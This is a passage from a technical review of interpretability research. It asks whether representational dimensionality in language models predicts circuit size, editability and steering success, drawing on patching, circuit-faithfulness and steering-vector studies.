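Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask how often a trained direction has a larger effect than copying the whole activation from one input to another, rather than what counts as an illusion. Copying the whole activation involves no training, so its effect shows how much the model itself transmits at that point.

Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and *w* the gradient of the output. For small changes, patching the whole activation changes the output by *w* · Δ, and patching along a direction *d* of length 1 changes it by

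(*d* · *w*)(*d* · Δ)

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to *d*, and the second is how much the inputs differ along it. Both can be large for a direction between *w* and Δ, even if *w* and Δ are poorly aligned. The effect is largest for the direction halfway between them, where it equals ½(*w* · Δ + |*w*||Δ|). In the copying network, *w* is (0, 2, 1) and Δ is (4, 0, 4), so changing the whole activation raises the output by 4, but changing it only along the best single direction raises the output by 8.3.

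Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle between *w* and the average Δ at the last state before the output in 13 models, using tasks with two possible answers, such as singular and plural verbs. The median angle was 79.7°, so only about 3% of the squared length of the average Δ lay along *w*, the direction that decides between the answers.

This is more direct evidence against premise 2 than the deletion experiment, because each pair of inputs was chosen to change the answer. Some of the remaining 97% may affect the probabilities of other words, and some may come from other differences between the inputs. But a spectrum of these changes would mostly describe directions that don't determine the answer.

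At that angle, the formula allows a single direction to have 3.3 times the effect of the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS in the usual way, which rewards larger effects, its median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times the whole activation's, depending on the model. When they trained it to match the whole activation's effect, it was typically within 3% of that effect. The excess therefore comes largely from the training objective.

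The problem is also common inside the network. In six small models, patching the direction found by DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS had an effect even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole input. Much of the excess over copying the whole activation came from trained directions that increased later layers' attention to the patched word.

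Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole activation can reveal an inflated effect, but it doesn't identify the right direction. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%). The diagonal in their copying network has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so it would pass.

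Steering is even less informative about premise 2, because the researcher chooses how far to move the activation. In the copying network, adding 2 to *h*₂ raises the output by 4, although the network never uses *h*₂ on its own. An auditor could therefore control the output by steering along *h*₂, but would look in the wrong place for the mechanism if they assumed that successful steering had located it.

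## Whether simpler representations come with smaller circuits

Premise 3 is that behaviors that use fewer directions run on smaller mechanisms. To test it, a researcher needs to measure each behavior's dimensionality and the size of its mechanism. Researchers usually measure size by counting the connections in the behavior's circuit, but this count depends on their choices at least as much as dimensionality does.

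### Circuit size and faithfulness

A circuit search treats the model as a graph, with a connection wherever one component can read what another has written to the residual stream. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers.

To test a circuit for indirect object identification, a researcher runs the model on the sentence about Mary and John and on a corrupted version with the names swapped. Connections in the circuit carry their values from the original sentence, and all the others carry values from the corrupted one. Let *Y* be the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit with *k* connections is

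*F*(*k*) = (*Y*(circuit) − *Y*(corrupted)) / (*Y*(original) − *Y*(corrupted))

Suppose *Y* is 3 for the original sentence. Swapping the names reverses the right answer, so *Y* is about −3 for the corrupted sentence. If a circuit of 500 connections gives a *Y* of 1.8, its faithfulness is 4.8/6, or 0.8. On this scale, a circuit with no preference for either name has a faithfulness of 0.5, and a circuit at the common threshold of 0.85 keeps only 70% of the model's original preference. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) points out that the score can also exceed 1, if the circuit outperforms the full model, or fall below 0.

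A network has far too many possible circuits to test them all, so researchers rank the connections and keep the top *k*. A popular ranking method, EAP-IG, applies attribution patching to connections and averages the gradient over several points between the original and corrupted values. Circuit size is the smallest *k* at which faithfulness reaches a chosen threshold.

One faithfulness threshold isn't enough to compare circuit sizes, because faithfulness can rise at different rates as connections are added. Suppose one behavior needs 100 connections to reach 80% faithfulness and 5,000 to reach 95%, while another needs 300 and 600. An auditor who wants a rough account would find the first behavior simpler, but one who wants a nearly complete account would find the second simpler.

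Circuit size also depends on whether the researcher adds up net or absolute contributions. *Through the Looking Glass* counts how many of a small transformer's 46,080 components account for a prediction, treating each MLP neuron and each channel of an attention head as a component. Some components raise the predicted token's score and others lower it, so most of their contributions cancel. Reaching 90% of the net contribution takes a median of 53 components, while reaching 90% of the total absolute contribution takes 23,971. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of the net contribution adds only 16% to 25% more components.

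### Several circuits for one behavior

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two almost entirely different circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2. Chen, Jin and colleagues trained an on-off switch for every connection, then repeated the training with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The resulting circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each always ranks the right name above the wrong one when all other connections are set to zero. They share only 96 connections, about twice as many as two random sets of the same sizes would.

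The same project produced a circuit of just three connections for this task, and Chen and colleagues could exclude any one of the three and still find good circuits. Estimates for one behavior in one model therefore range from three connections to more than a thousand. Chen and colleagues' test is more lenient than a faithfulness threshold, because the right name only has to beat the wrong one. Still, any size a search returns is only an upper bound, so a behavior could rank as complex just because the search did poorly on it.

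Larger circuits don't always perform better, either. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, the remaining network still included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, yet it preferred the right name only 46% of the time. The 96 missing connections may have been important in that setting, or the other 30,000 may have interfered. The training also rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task. *Through the Looking Glass* reports similar behavior in Llama-3.2-1B, where the retained part of the graph preserved 12%, 12%, 0% and then 38% of the predictions as it grew.

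The choice of prompts adds more variation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model has to predict D. They chose tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

Circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger, but the extra connections probably came from the search rather than from a more complex copying mechanism. Connections found in only one band also helped in the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules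 that relied on different components. The tests distinguished the two rules.

They also found that a common shortcut can inflate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The shortcut is to keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected.

The opposite problem is that one circuit can combine several mechanisms and still have high faithfulness. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit for the box questions had 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size found on the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, at least as high as the separate circuits did on their own tasks.

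This can happen within a single task as well. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. A behavior defined by varied prompts could therefore have a large circuit because it combines several small ones. Pooling varied examples can also raise the number of directions, so circuit size and the number of directions could be correlated even if premise 3 is false.

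### A small core inside a large circuit

A single search on one set of prompts can also support two very different circuit sizes. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studied how models predict whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a thing, such as a storm. Punzo and colleagues compared each model's average score for more than 400 nouns for people with its average score for a similar number of nouns for things. They used only the sentence pairs that the model handled correctly, slightly under half of the total.

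They then enlarged the circuit until faithfulness reached 85%. In a separate test, they removed connections from the full model, 20 at a time.

| Model | Connections in the circuit | Faithfulness without the top 20 | Faithfulness without the most damaging other 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1,342 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
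| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

Reproducing the behavior takes thousands of connections, but removing the top 20 almost eliminates it. An auditor may therefore need only those 20 to disable the behavior, but needs the whole circuit to explain it. Punzo and colleagues removed the whole circuit, repeated the search and found no backup circuit. Their method might have missed one, since Chen and colleagues found nearly separate circuits only by training for them.

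How circuit sizes compare between models depends on the unit of measurement. Punzo and colleagues describe Qwen's circuit as much smaller than the others because it contains 1.74% of the model's connections, compared with 7% to 13% in the other models. But it has more than twice as many connections as Gemma's. They also count all the links between two components as one connection. Counting each link separately, as Elimadi does, gives GPT-2's circuit 3,188 connections instead of 1,342.

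The study offers weak evidence against premise 3. At the start of all four models, the first two principal directions at the verb separate verbs that suggest a person from verbs that suggest a thing, yet the circuit has thousands of connections. The evidence is weak because the model still has to combine the verb with the rest of the sentence and turn the result into a preference among hundreds of nouns, and those later steps may use many more directions.

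### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers may not know where to intervene in a model even after reliably locating what they want to change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject of a sentence, restored the original values in a few neighboring MLP layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. To edit the fact, they mainly used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer.

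Editing a layer generally worked no better for the facts stored there than for other facts. The correlation between how strongly a fact was localized to a layer and how well editing that layer worked was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the location of the fact raised this only to 94.8%.

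However, ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for location to explain. The result shows that this kind of edit can work even when we don't know where the fact is stored, but it doesn't show that the localization method was wrong.

One reason is the unused pathways that Makelov and colleagues found. *Through the Looking Glass* adds that an edit's effect depends heavily on its depth in the network. A vector written before the second layer keeps about 10% of its direction by the output, while one written in the last third keeps up to 80%. In one example, installing a new association in a single spare neuron moved the target token from 578th place to first and raised the model's loss on other text by only 0.25%.

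The spare neuron was not part of any existing mechanism for that association, so finding such a mechanism would not have helped. For premise 4, this means a small circuit could make a behavior easier to locate without making it easier to edit.

### A controlled test with adversarial training

In September 2026, Elimadi tested directly whether a model with simpler representations has smaller circuits. Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 Small further on the same billion tokens in the same order. The standard model had ordinary training. The robust model had adversarial training, in which an algorithm repeatedly searches for small changes to the token embeddings that increase the model's loss. Half of the robust model's training loss came from these altered inputs. After training, such an attack raised the loss by 1.64 in the standard model but only 0.36 in the robust one. Both models answered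 more than 99% of the indirect object identification prompts correctly.

The robust model's representations were simpler in several ways. An SAE of the same size reconstructed its activations with 2.65% less error than the standard model's. At the relevant words in the prompts, it had 1,196 active SAE features, 26% fewer than the standard model's 1,612. In the robust model, 276 features accounted for 90% of the features' total estimated effect on the answer, compared with 343 in the standard model.

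If simpler representations always came with smaller circuits, the robust model would need fewer connections at every level of faithfulness. Elimadi measured faithfulness for circuits of increasing size:

| Connections kept | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
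| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The robust model needs 1,000 connections to reach 70% faithfulness, and the standard model needs 512. Both need 1,000 to reach 85%. At 90%, the robust model still needs 1,000, while the standard model needs 4,000. At 95%, the robust model needs 2,000 and the standard model needs 16,000.

The robust models' advantage at high faithfulness appeared repeatedly. Elimadi trained six robust models with different settings, and all reached 95% faithfulness with 2,000 connections. In another pair trained on different text, the robust model needed 2,000 connections and the standard model 8,000. The reversal at 70%, where robust models needed more connections, was less consistent. It appeared in five of the six robust models but not in the pair trained on different text, where the robust model again needed fewer. Elimadi also doesn't regard circuits below 85% as faithful, so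 the reversal is weak evidence against premise 3.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Elimadi tested only 16 circuit sizes, so the robust model could cross 95% faithfulness anywhere between 1,000 and 2,000 connections, and the standard model between 8,000 and 16,000. The ratio could therefore be from 4 to 16. The robust model's faithfulness drops back to 92% at 4,000 connections. If we require a circuit to stay above 95% as it grows, the robust model needs 8,000 connections, and its advantage falls from eightfold to twofold. Each result comes from one search on 200 prompts, with no estimate of how much repeated searches would differ.

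Robustness itself might account for some of the difference. Measuring faithfulness means feeding corrupted values through every connection outside the circuit. A model trained to tolerate altered inputs may be less affected by these values, which would raise the circuit's measured faithfulness even if the model's mechanism were no smaller.

The participation ratio would have been a poor guide to these results. It fell only from 3.82 in the standard model to 3.72 in the main robust model. Another robust model had a ratio of 3.78, closer to the standard model's, but needed as few connections as the main robust model at both 90% and 95%. The power-law exponent changed more clearly, from 0.92 to 0.99. Elimadi excluded the five largest directions when fitting the exponent. Those directions probably dominate the participation ratio, which would hide changes in the rest of the spectrum.

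The experiment also compares one behavior across several models, while an auditor needs to compare many behaviors within one model. A direct test of premise 3 would measure dimensionality and circuit size for each of those behaviors, using the same kinds of prompts and the same search. The model would also have to perform them about equally well, which is hard to arrange. Elimadi tried a second task, in which the model completes a range of years with a later year, but the robust model scored only 0.44 and the standard model 0.67. A smaller circuit on that task could reflect a weaker behavior.

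*Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) tests the related idea that simpler tasks produce lower-dimensional representations. The experiment used 2,268 synthetic models and tasks with ranks from 1 to 64, where a higher-rank task involves more independent directions. Each model's lowest stable rank and lowest effective rank had almost no correlation with the rank of its task (0.008 and 0.004). The paper attributes the low ranks in early layers to the network's depth and activation function. Other layers might reflect the task better, but a layer's dimensionality can depend much more on the architecture than on the task.

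### Why a collapsed model looks legible

The failed training runs in *Through the Looking Glass* had lower participation ratios than the successful ones but higher legibility scores. The legibility score is the percentage of a neuron's eight most activating tokens that the researcher correctly predicts from the neuron's weights and a table with one row per token. Each row is the average, over many contexts, of the activations entering the layer for that token.

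The eight runs differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Run | Perplexity | Legibility score | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.00 | 34.6 | 103.0 |
| 2 | 19.02 | 35.4 | 102.6 |
| 3 | 19.09 | 33.6 | 106.7 |
| 4 | 19.10 | 35.5 | 105.5 |
| 5 | 19.65 | 38.4 | 98.4 |
| 6 (failed) | 21.62 | 48.7 | 45.7 |
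| 7 (failed) | 24.39 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| 8 (failed) | 39.51 | 49.2 | 30.3 |

Even among the successful runs, the one with the lowest participation ratio had the highest legibility score and the highest perplexity, but five runs are too few to establish a trend.

An extreme case shows why a collapsed model scores so well. Suppose every row of the token table lies along one direction *v*, so that the row for token *t* is *c*ₜ*v*. A neuron with weights *w* then receives the input *c*ₜ(*w* · *v*). The tokens that activate it most are those with the largest *c*ₜ if *w* · *v* is positive, and those with the smallest *c*ₜ if it is negative. Every neuron in the layer therefore has one of two lists of top tokens, and the sign of *w* · *v* predicts which. The legibility score would be perfect even though the neurons could distinguish very little.

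Another test in the paper produced almost exactly this result. It measured how well a single name described each neuron's response, and a model with nearly one-dimensional representations scored 16.9 times as high as expected by chance. But its 1,536 neurons shared only nine names. Such a score is therefore misleading unless the researcher also reports how many different names the neurons receive.

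Circuit size can be misleading for the same reason. In the worst failed run, one component accounted for 90% of a prediction, and removing one component was enough to change it. This run fits premise 3, with few dimensions and a small circuit, but only because the model had lost most of its ability to tell inputs apart. Poor training doesn't always shrink the circuit. Among models with a different activation function, three runs that missed the quality standard had component counts in the same range as the five that met it.

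*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that, among networks of similar size, those with fewer effective dimensions in their final layer tended to be less accurate. This is only a correlation, but lost information could explain it. A representation can become low-dimensional because the model has discarded irrelevant variation or because it has lost distinctions it needs. The participation ratio can be the same in both cases, so researchers also have to compare performance.

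An auditor comparing behaviors within one model would need to check performance on each behavior separately. Perplexity on general text could be normal even if the model performed one behavior badly, and a behavior the model had barely learned could then rank as the simplest.

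## Tests of geometry as a forecast of steering success

Premise 4 is that a dimensionality measure, taken before any intervention, predicts where interpretability methods succeed. Most of the direct evidence concerns steering, because researchers can score thousands of steered responses automatically, whereas finding each circuit requires a separate search. These studies mostly measure how closely a concept's examples align with one direction, which is related to dimensionality but different from it, and few measure dimensionality itself.

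*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that steering works well for some concepts and badly for others, and that its effect on a single concept can vary widely from one input to the next. The studies in this section respond to that problem.

### Agreement among difference vectors

Researchers usually build steering vectors with contrastive activation addition (CAA). They collect pairs of inputs, one that shows the behavior and one that doesn't, and subtract the model's activation on the second from its activation on the first. The steering vector is the average of these differences.

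*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested CAA on 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat. Each question had two possible answers, and the steering effect was the change in the logit difference between the intended answer and the other one. Steering helped on average, but it made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors.

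Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviors could be steered well. One was agreement, the average cosine between the individual difference vectors and the steering vector. The other was separation, the distance between the two groups of activations along the steering direction, measured in standard deviations. Behaviors with higher agreement or separation showed larger steering effects and had fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

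Agreement between the difference vectors predicts effect size partly because it affects the length of the steering vector. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel in the average, which makes the steering vector shorter. If all the differences have length 1 and the average cosine between pairs is *a*, the steering vector has a length of about √*a*. With *a* = 0.64 its length is 0.8, and with *a* = 0.16 it is 0.4. Adding the first vector then moves the activations twice as far as adding the second, even if both directions are equally good. But shortening a vector usually changes the size of its effect and not the sign, so length can't easily explain why agreement also predicts how many questions move the wrong way.

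Even when agreement is high, more than one direction can work. Braun and colleagues built vectors for each behavior from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions and some without. The vectors performed about equally well, though the cosine similarity between them was as low as 0.07.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer study of the same data, Braun (2026) concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. That could explain low agreement, but badly matched examples would also lower it. These experiments also steered only at layer 13, which could be the wrong layer.

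### The cost of finding a good vector

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) vary the layer and argue that a useful single direction often exists but can take a lot of work to find. They studied 20 concepts, such as sycophancy, humor and constant references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in models with 2, 27 and 70 billion parameters. For each concept, they combined five pairs of opposing instructions with 100 questions to get 500 difference vectors at every layer.

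A search algorithm then tried 50 combinations of layer and steering strength. Another language model scored the responses from 0 to 100 for how strongly they expressed the concept and for how coherent they were. Utility was the average of these scores, and search effort was the number of trials it took to reach 95% of the best utility found in that run.

Their first predictor is alignment, the average cosine between all pairs of difference vectors at the last token of the prompt. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment reduced the average number of trials from 13.7 to 8.2, a reported reduction of 39.8%. The best utility changed by only 0.16 points on average, but it fell noticeably for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case.

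However, any restriction to 15 layers speeds up a search if it keeps the good ones, and a much simpler rule than alignment might have kept them. In the published list of best settings, 19 of the 20 concepts in Gemma 3 27B have their best layer between 28 and 42. One block of 15 neighboring layers per model, chosen with hindsight, would include the best layer for 53 of the 60 combinations (88%), while the alignment ranking included it 75% of the time. Alignment is still useful for a model that nobody has steered before, because there is no list of good layers for it.

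Alignment says where to steer, but concepts with similar alignment can still differ in difficulty. To explain the rest, Robertson and colleagues introduce granularity:

granularity = average cosine between differences that share a question / average cosine between all differences

Suppose the first average is 0.6 and the second is 0.5, so granularity is 1.2. The five instruction pairs give fairly similar directions within each question, but the shared direction varies between questions, so a single steering vector can only approximate the direction for each question.

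Across the 60 combinations, granularity (averaged over layers) correlated at 0.44 with search cost and −0.46 with the best utility. These results bear most directly on premise 4, because a direction that changes with the question spans more dimensions than a fixed one. Both correlations are moderate, and three things make them harder to interpret.

The 60 combinations are 20 concepts measured in three models, and they are not independent cases because concepts tend to behave alike across models. The share of variation in direction that comes from the question, for example, has a rank correlation of 0.62 to 0.87 between models. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with utility would run from −0.64 to −0.23 with 60 independent cases, but from −0.75 to −0.02 with 20. Pooling the models doesn't seem to create the relationship, though, since the published values for each concept give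 rank correlations of −0.38, −0.45 and −0.51 within the three models.

Low granularity is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the direction depends on the wording of the instructions. Half of the concepts in Gemma 3 27B have a granularity below 1, which means that differences sharing a question are less similar to each other than differences in general. This can happen because the average over all pairs includes pairs that share an instruction, while pairs that share a question never share an instruction. If the direction depended only on the instruction, and different instructions had a cosine of 0.5, the overall average would be about 0.6 and granularity would be 0.83.

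The utility score has another problem because some behaviors lower the coherence score however a researcher induces them. When Robertson and colleagues simply instructed Gemma 3 27B to be apathetic or self-deprecating, its coherence averaged only 46 and 48 out of 100. When they steered the model instead, the highest utility it reached was lower for these two concepts than for any other. These low scores may reflect how the judge rates such answers more than how the model represents the concepts.

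### From alignment to a number of directions

Alignment and granularity do not measure dimensionality, but alignment limits the participation ratio. Robertson and colleagues do not report this limit, which is derived below.

Rescale all the difference vectors to length 1 and don't center them. The formula that computes the participation ratio from pairs of inputs then becomes

PR = 1 / (average squared cosine over all pairs)

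If the alignment, which is the average cosine, is *a*, then the average squared cosine is at least *a*², because an average of squares is never below the square of the average. The participation ratio is therefore at most 1/*a*². For an alignment of 0.5, the participation ratio is at most 4.

| Alignment (average cosine between pairs) | Average cosine with the steering vector | Highest possible participation ratio |
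|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.2 |

The middle column shows alignment converted to the measure Braun and colleagues used. For many vectors of length 1, this measure is the square root of the alignment.

High alignment therefore guarantees a low participation ratio, but the converse is false. Suppose half of the differences point one way and half point the opposite way. They all lie on one line, so the participation ratio is 1, the lowest possible value. But the average cosine is about 0, and the differences cancel, leaving no steering vector. An auditor who used the participation ratio would rank this behavior as the easiest to steer.

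The derivation also depends on not centering the vectors, because centering would remove the steering vector itself and leave only the directions in which the examples differ. Robertson and colleagues used eight concepts to test whether those directions are useful. They averaged the differences for each question, centered the averages, and steered along the direction with the most variance. This direction was almost perpendicular to the ordinary steering vector, with a cosine of 0.04 to 0.12, and was nearly useless for inducing the concept. Utility fell by 18.8 points on average.

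An uncentered participation ratio might still forecast steering success, because it is always low when alignment is high. But it would do so by measuring alignment indirectly, and alignment itself is easier to compute and accounts for the signs of the differences.

### A direct test of intrinsic dimension

One study does compare a dimensionality measure with steering success across many behaviors. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used 38 data sets covering personality, truthfulness and safety, and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. At each layer, they computed four measures from half of the data:

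- **Signal-to-noise ratio:** the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations.
- **Alignment:** the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector.
- **Manifold capacity:** how few random dimensions are enough to keep the two groups separable by a flat boundary.
- **Intrinsic dimension:** the TwoNN estimate for the set of difference vectors.

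They used the other half to measure steerability, which is how fast the intended answer's logit rises relative to the other answer's as the steering vector gets stronger.

| Measure | Correlation with steerability in the six models | Correlation after controlling for layer, all models pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.60 |
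| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.07 |

Intrinsic dimension is by far the weakest predictor. If behaviors with fewer dimensions were easier to steer, as premise 4 holds, the correlation would be negative. It was negative for the personality data sets (−0.07 to −0.29) but positive for safety (0.40 to 0.62) and truthfulness (0.19 to 0.55). An auditor who started with the lowest-dimensional behaviors would have done slightly better than chance on personality and worse than chance on safety.

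The result doesn't rule out the participation ratio as a predictor, because Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test it. The participation ratio and TwoNN can differ greatly for the same set of difference vectors. Suppose every difference is the same long vector plus a little independent noise in 50 directions. Alignment and the uncentered participation ratio are then both close to 1, but TwoNN would estimate a dimension in the dozens because the distances between neighbors come entirely from the noise.

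The successful measures may also partly reflect the length of the steering vector. Steerability is a slope per unit of the steering vector, so a longer vector automatically scores higher, and the signal-to-noise ratio includes the vector's squared length. On the personality data sets, squared length alone had correlations of 0.60 to 0.72 with steerability in the Qwen and Gemma models. Length doesn't explain the whole result, however, because in the two Llama models its correlation was close to zero while the full ratio still reached 0.65 and 0.70.

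To find out why the measures work, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. Signal-to-noise ratio and alignment had rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.90 with how close the CAA vector came to that direction. Both measures were only weakly related to how many other features were active and how much the features overlapped. Intrinsic dimension had a correlation of −0.42 with recovery of the true direction across all the artificial data sets, but almost none when the number of features and their overlap were held fixed.

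This suggests a different reading of the evidence from the one in premise 4. Steering may succeed when the examples are good enough to estimate a direction accurately, however many dimensions the model uses for the behavior. Better examples will help an auditor if poor examples caused the failure, but not if the behavior has a steering dimensionality above 1.

### Predictors close to the outcome

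The highest correlations come from linear accessibility, a measure that is close to the outcome it predicts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) computes it with the logit lens. A model's final step turns the last activation into scores for the next token, and the logit lens applies that step to the activation at an earlier layer. Linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which the right answer gets the highest score at that layer. Computing it requires no training or steering.

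Billa compared 24 concept families. Each had two one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood", and a similar number of prompts built from consistent templates. Billa measured the steering effect as the increase in the probability of a chosen answer. In five models, the rank correlation between a family's highest accessibility at any layer and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91.

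Some of this correlation comes from concepts with an accessibility near zero, which steering hardly affected. Among families with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was only 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B, but it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models.

The result also depends heavily on the controlled design. In an earlier comparison of families that differed in their number of answers and prompt format, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant (*p* = 0.54). Billa plausibly attributes the weaker correlation to these differences. But the behaviors an auditor examines, such as flattery, refusal and arithmetic, would differ from one another at least as much as those families did.

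Accessibility and steering success both depend on the model's final step. Near the end of the network, few layers remain to transform an added vector, so applying the final step directly to the vector gives roughly its effect on a token's probability. Accessibility measures whether that same step can already read the answer from the layer. A high correlation between the two confirms that the vector reaches the output, but it provides little evidence about the mechanism that produces the answer. A trained probe, which doesn't depend on the final step, predicted steering success poorly. It could classify the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, even early ones where steering had no effect.

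Choosing layers by accessibility might also give the wrong ones for broader behaviors. Accessibility was zero for roughly the first 70% to 80% of the layers, so it favors late layers. But the best layers that Robertson and colleagues found for steering concepts such as sycophancy and humor in Gemma 3 27B were near the middle of the network.

The most useful part of the experiment for premise 4 may be that the erasure count stayed constant while steering effects varied, so the count can't predict the variation. Every family has two answers, which limits its erasure count to at most 1. The largest steering effect in Gemma-2-2B ranged from zero for "ancient" and "modern" to almost 20 percentage points for "Europe" and "Asia".

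Billa also reports that the number of "steerable" concepts, defined as those with an accessibility above 0.1, grows with model size, from 5 of 23 in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to 9 of 23 in a 6.9-billion-parameter one. This count is based on the predictor rather than on the results of steering. The measured effects of steering grew less regularly with model size.

| Pythia model | Concepts counted as steerable | Average steering effect |
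|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5 of 23 | 0.011 |
| 410M | 6 of 23 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 7 of 23 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 9 of 23 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 9 of 23 | 0.037 |

The average effect is as large in the 410-million-parameter model as in the one with 6.9 billion.

### Crowded SAE features

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) made predictions from an SAE's weights alone, before running the language model. For each feature more active on harmful prompts than on neutral text, they measured how much of its direction they had to add to raise the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

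Crowded features, whose directions are similar to those of many other features, needed less force. The relationship was strongest in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where the rank correlation between the required force and a feature's average cosine with its 50 nearest neighbors was −0.546 across 73 features. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlations for this measure and for the cosine with the single nearest neighbor were between −0.16 and −0.27. In Qwen3-8B, there was no relationship among the features that reached the threshold, and crowded features were more likely to miss it.

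Even where the ranking worked, predictions of the required steering strength were very poor. In Khan and colleagues' test on held-out features, a regression on three measures explained at most 7% of the variance in the logarithm of the required strength. They tried only eight positive strengths, and most features in the main Gemma-2-2B experiment needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5, so there was little variation to predict. Their keyword test for refusals also missed 42.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified.

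Crowding may predict steering success only because of which features are nearby. The neighbors of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as well aligned with the average direction of the selected features, which Khan and colleagues treat as the refusal direction. A feature surrounded by refusal features probably overlaps with the refusal direction itself, and the more it overlaps, the less force it needs. If this explanation is right, crowding around an unrelated topic would not help.

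The comparison is also between features for the same behavior. An auditor could use it to choose among candidate features for refusal, but not to tell whether refusal is easier to steer than another behavior.

### Prediction after steering has begun

Steering success is easier to forecast if the researcher can start the intervention first. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small language models toward 150 concepts on 50 prompts, at many strengths, and collected 1.4 million responses. Another model labeled each response as successfully steered, steered too weakly, or steered so strongly that it became incoherent.

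They then trained a classifier to predict the label from the first few tokens. It compares activations with and without steering at several layers, including how much of the change still points along the steering vector after later layers have processed it. On 30 concepts outside the training data, its macro-F1 score, which averages performance over the three labels, was around 0.7 out of 1. The first two tokens supplied over 75% of the predictive information for vectors built from average differences.

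The classifier rarely missed responses that were too strong, but it mistook 20% to 37% of successes for responses that were too weak. Fan and colleagues still used it to try the most promising strengths first, and achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens.

This isn't evidence for premise 4, because the classifier needs a steering vector and has to apply it. The classifier can stop bad attempts early using little compute. An auditor with a hundred behaviors could use it to reduce the compute needed to steer each one, but not to decide which ones to try.

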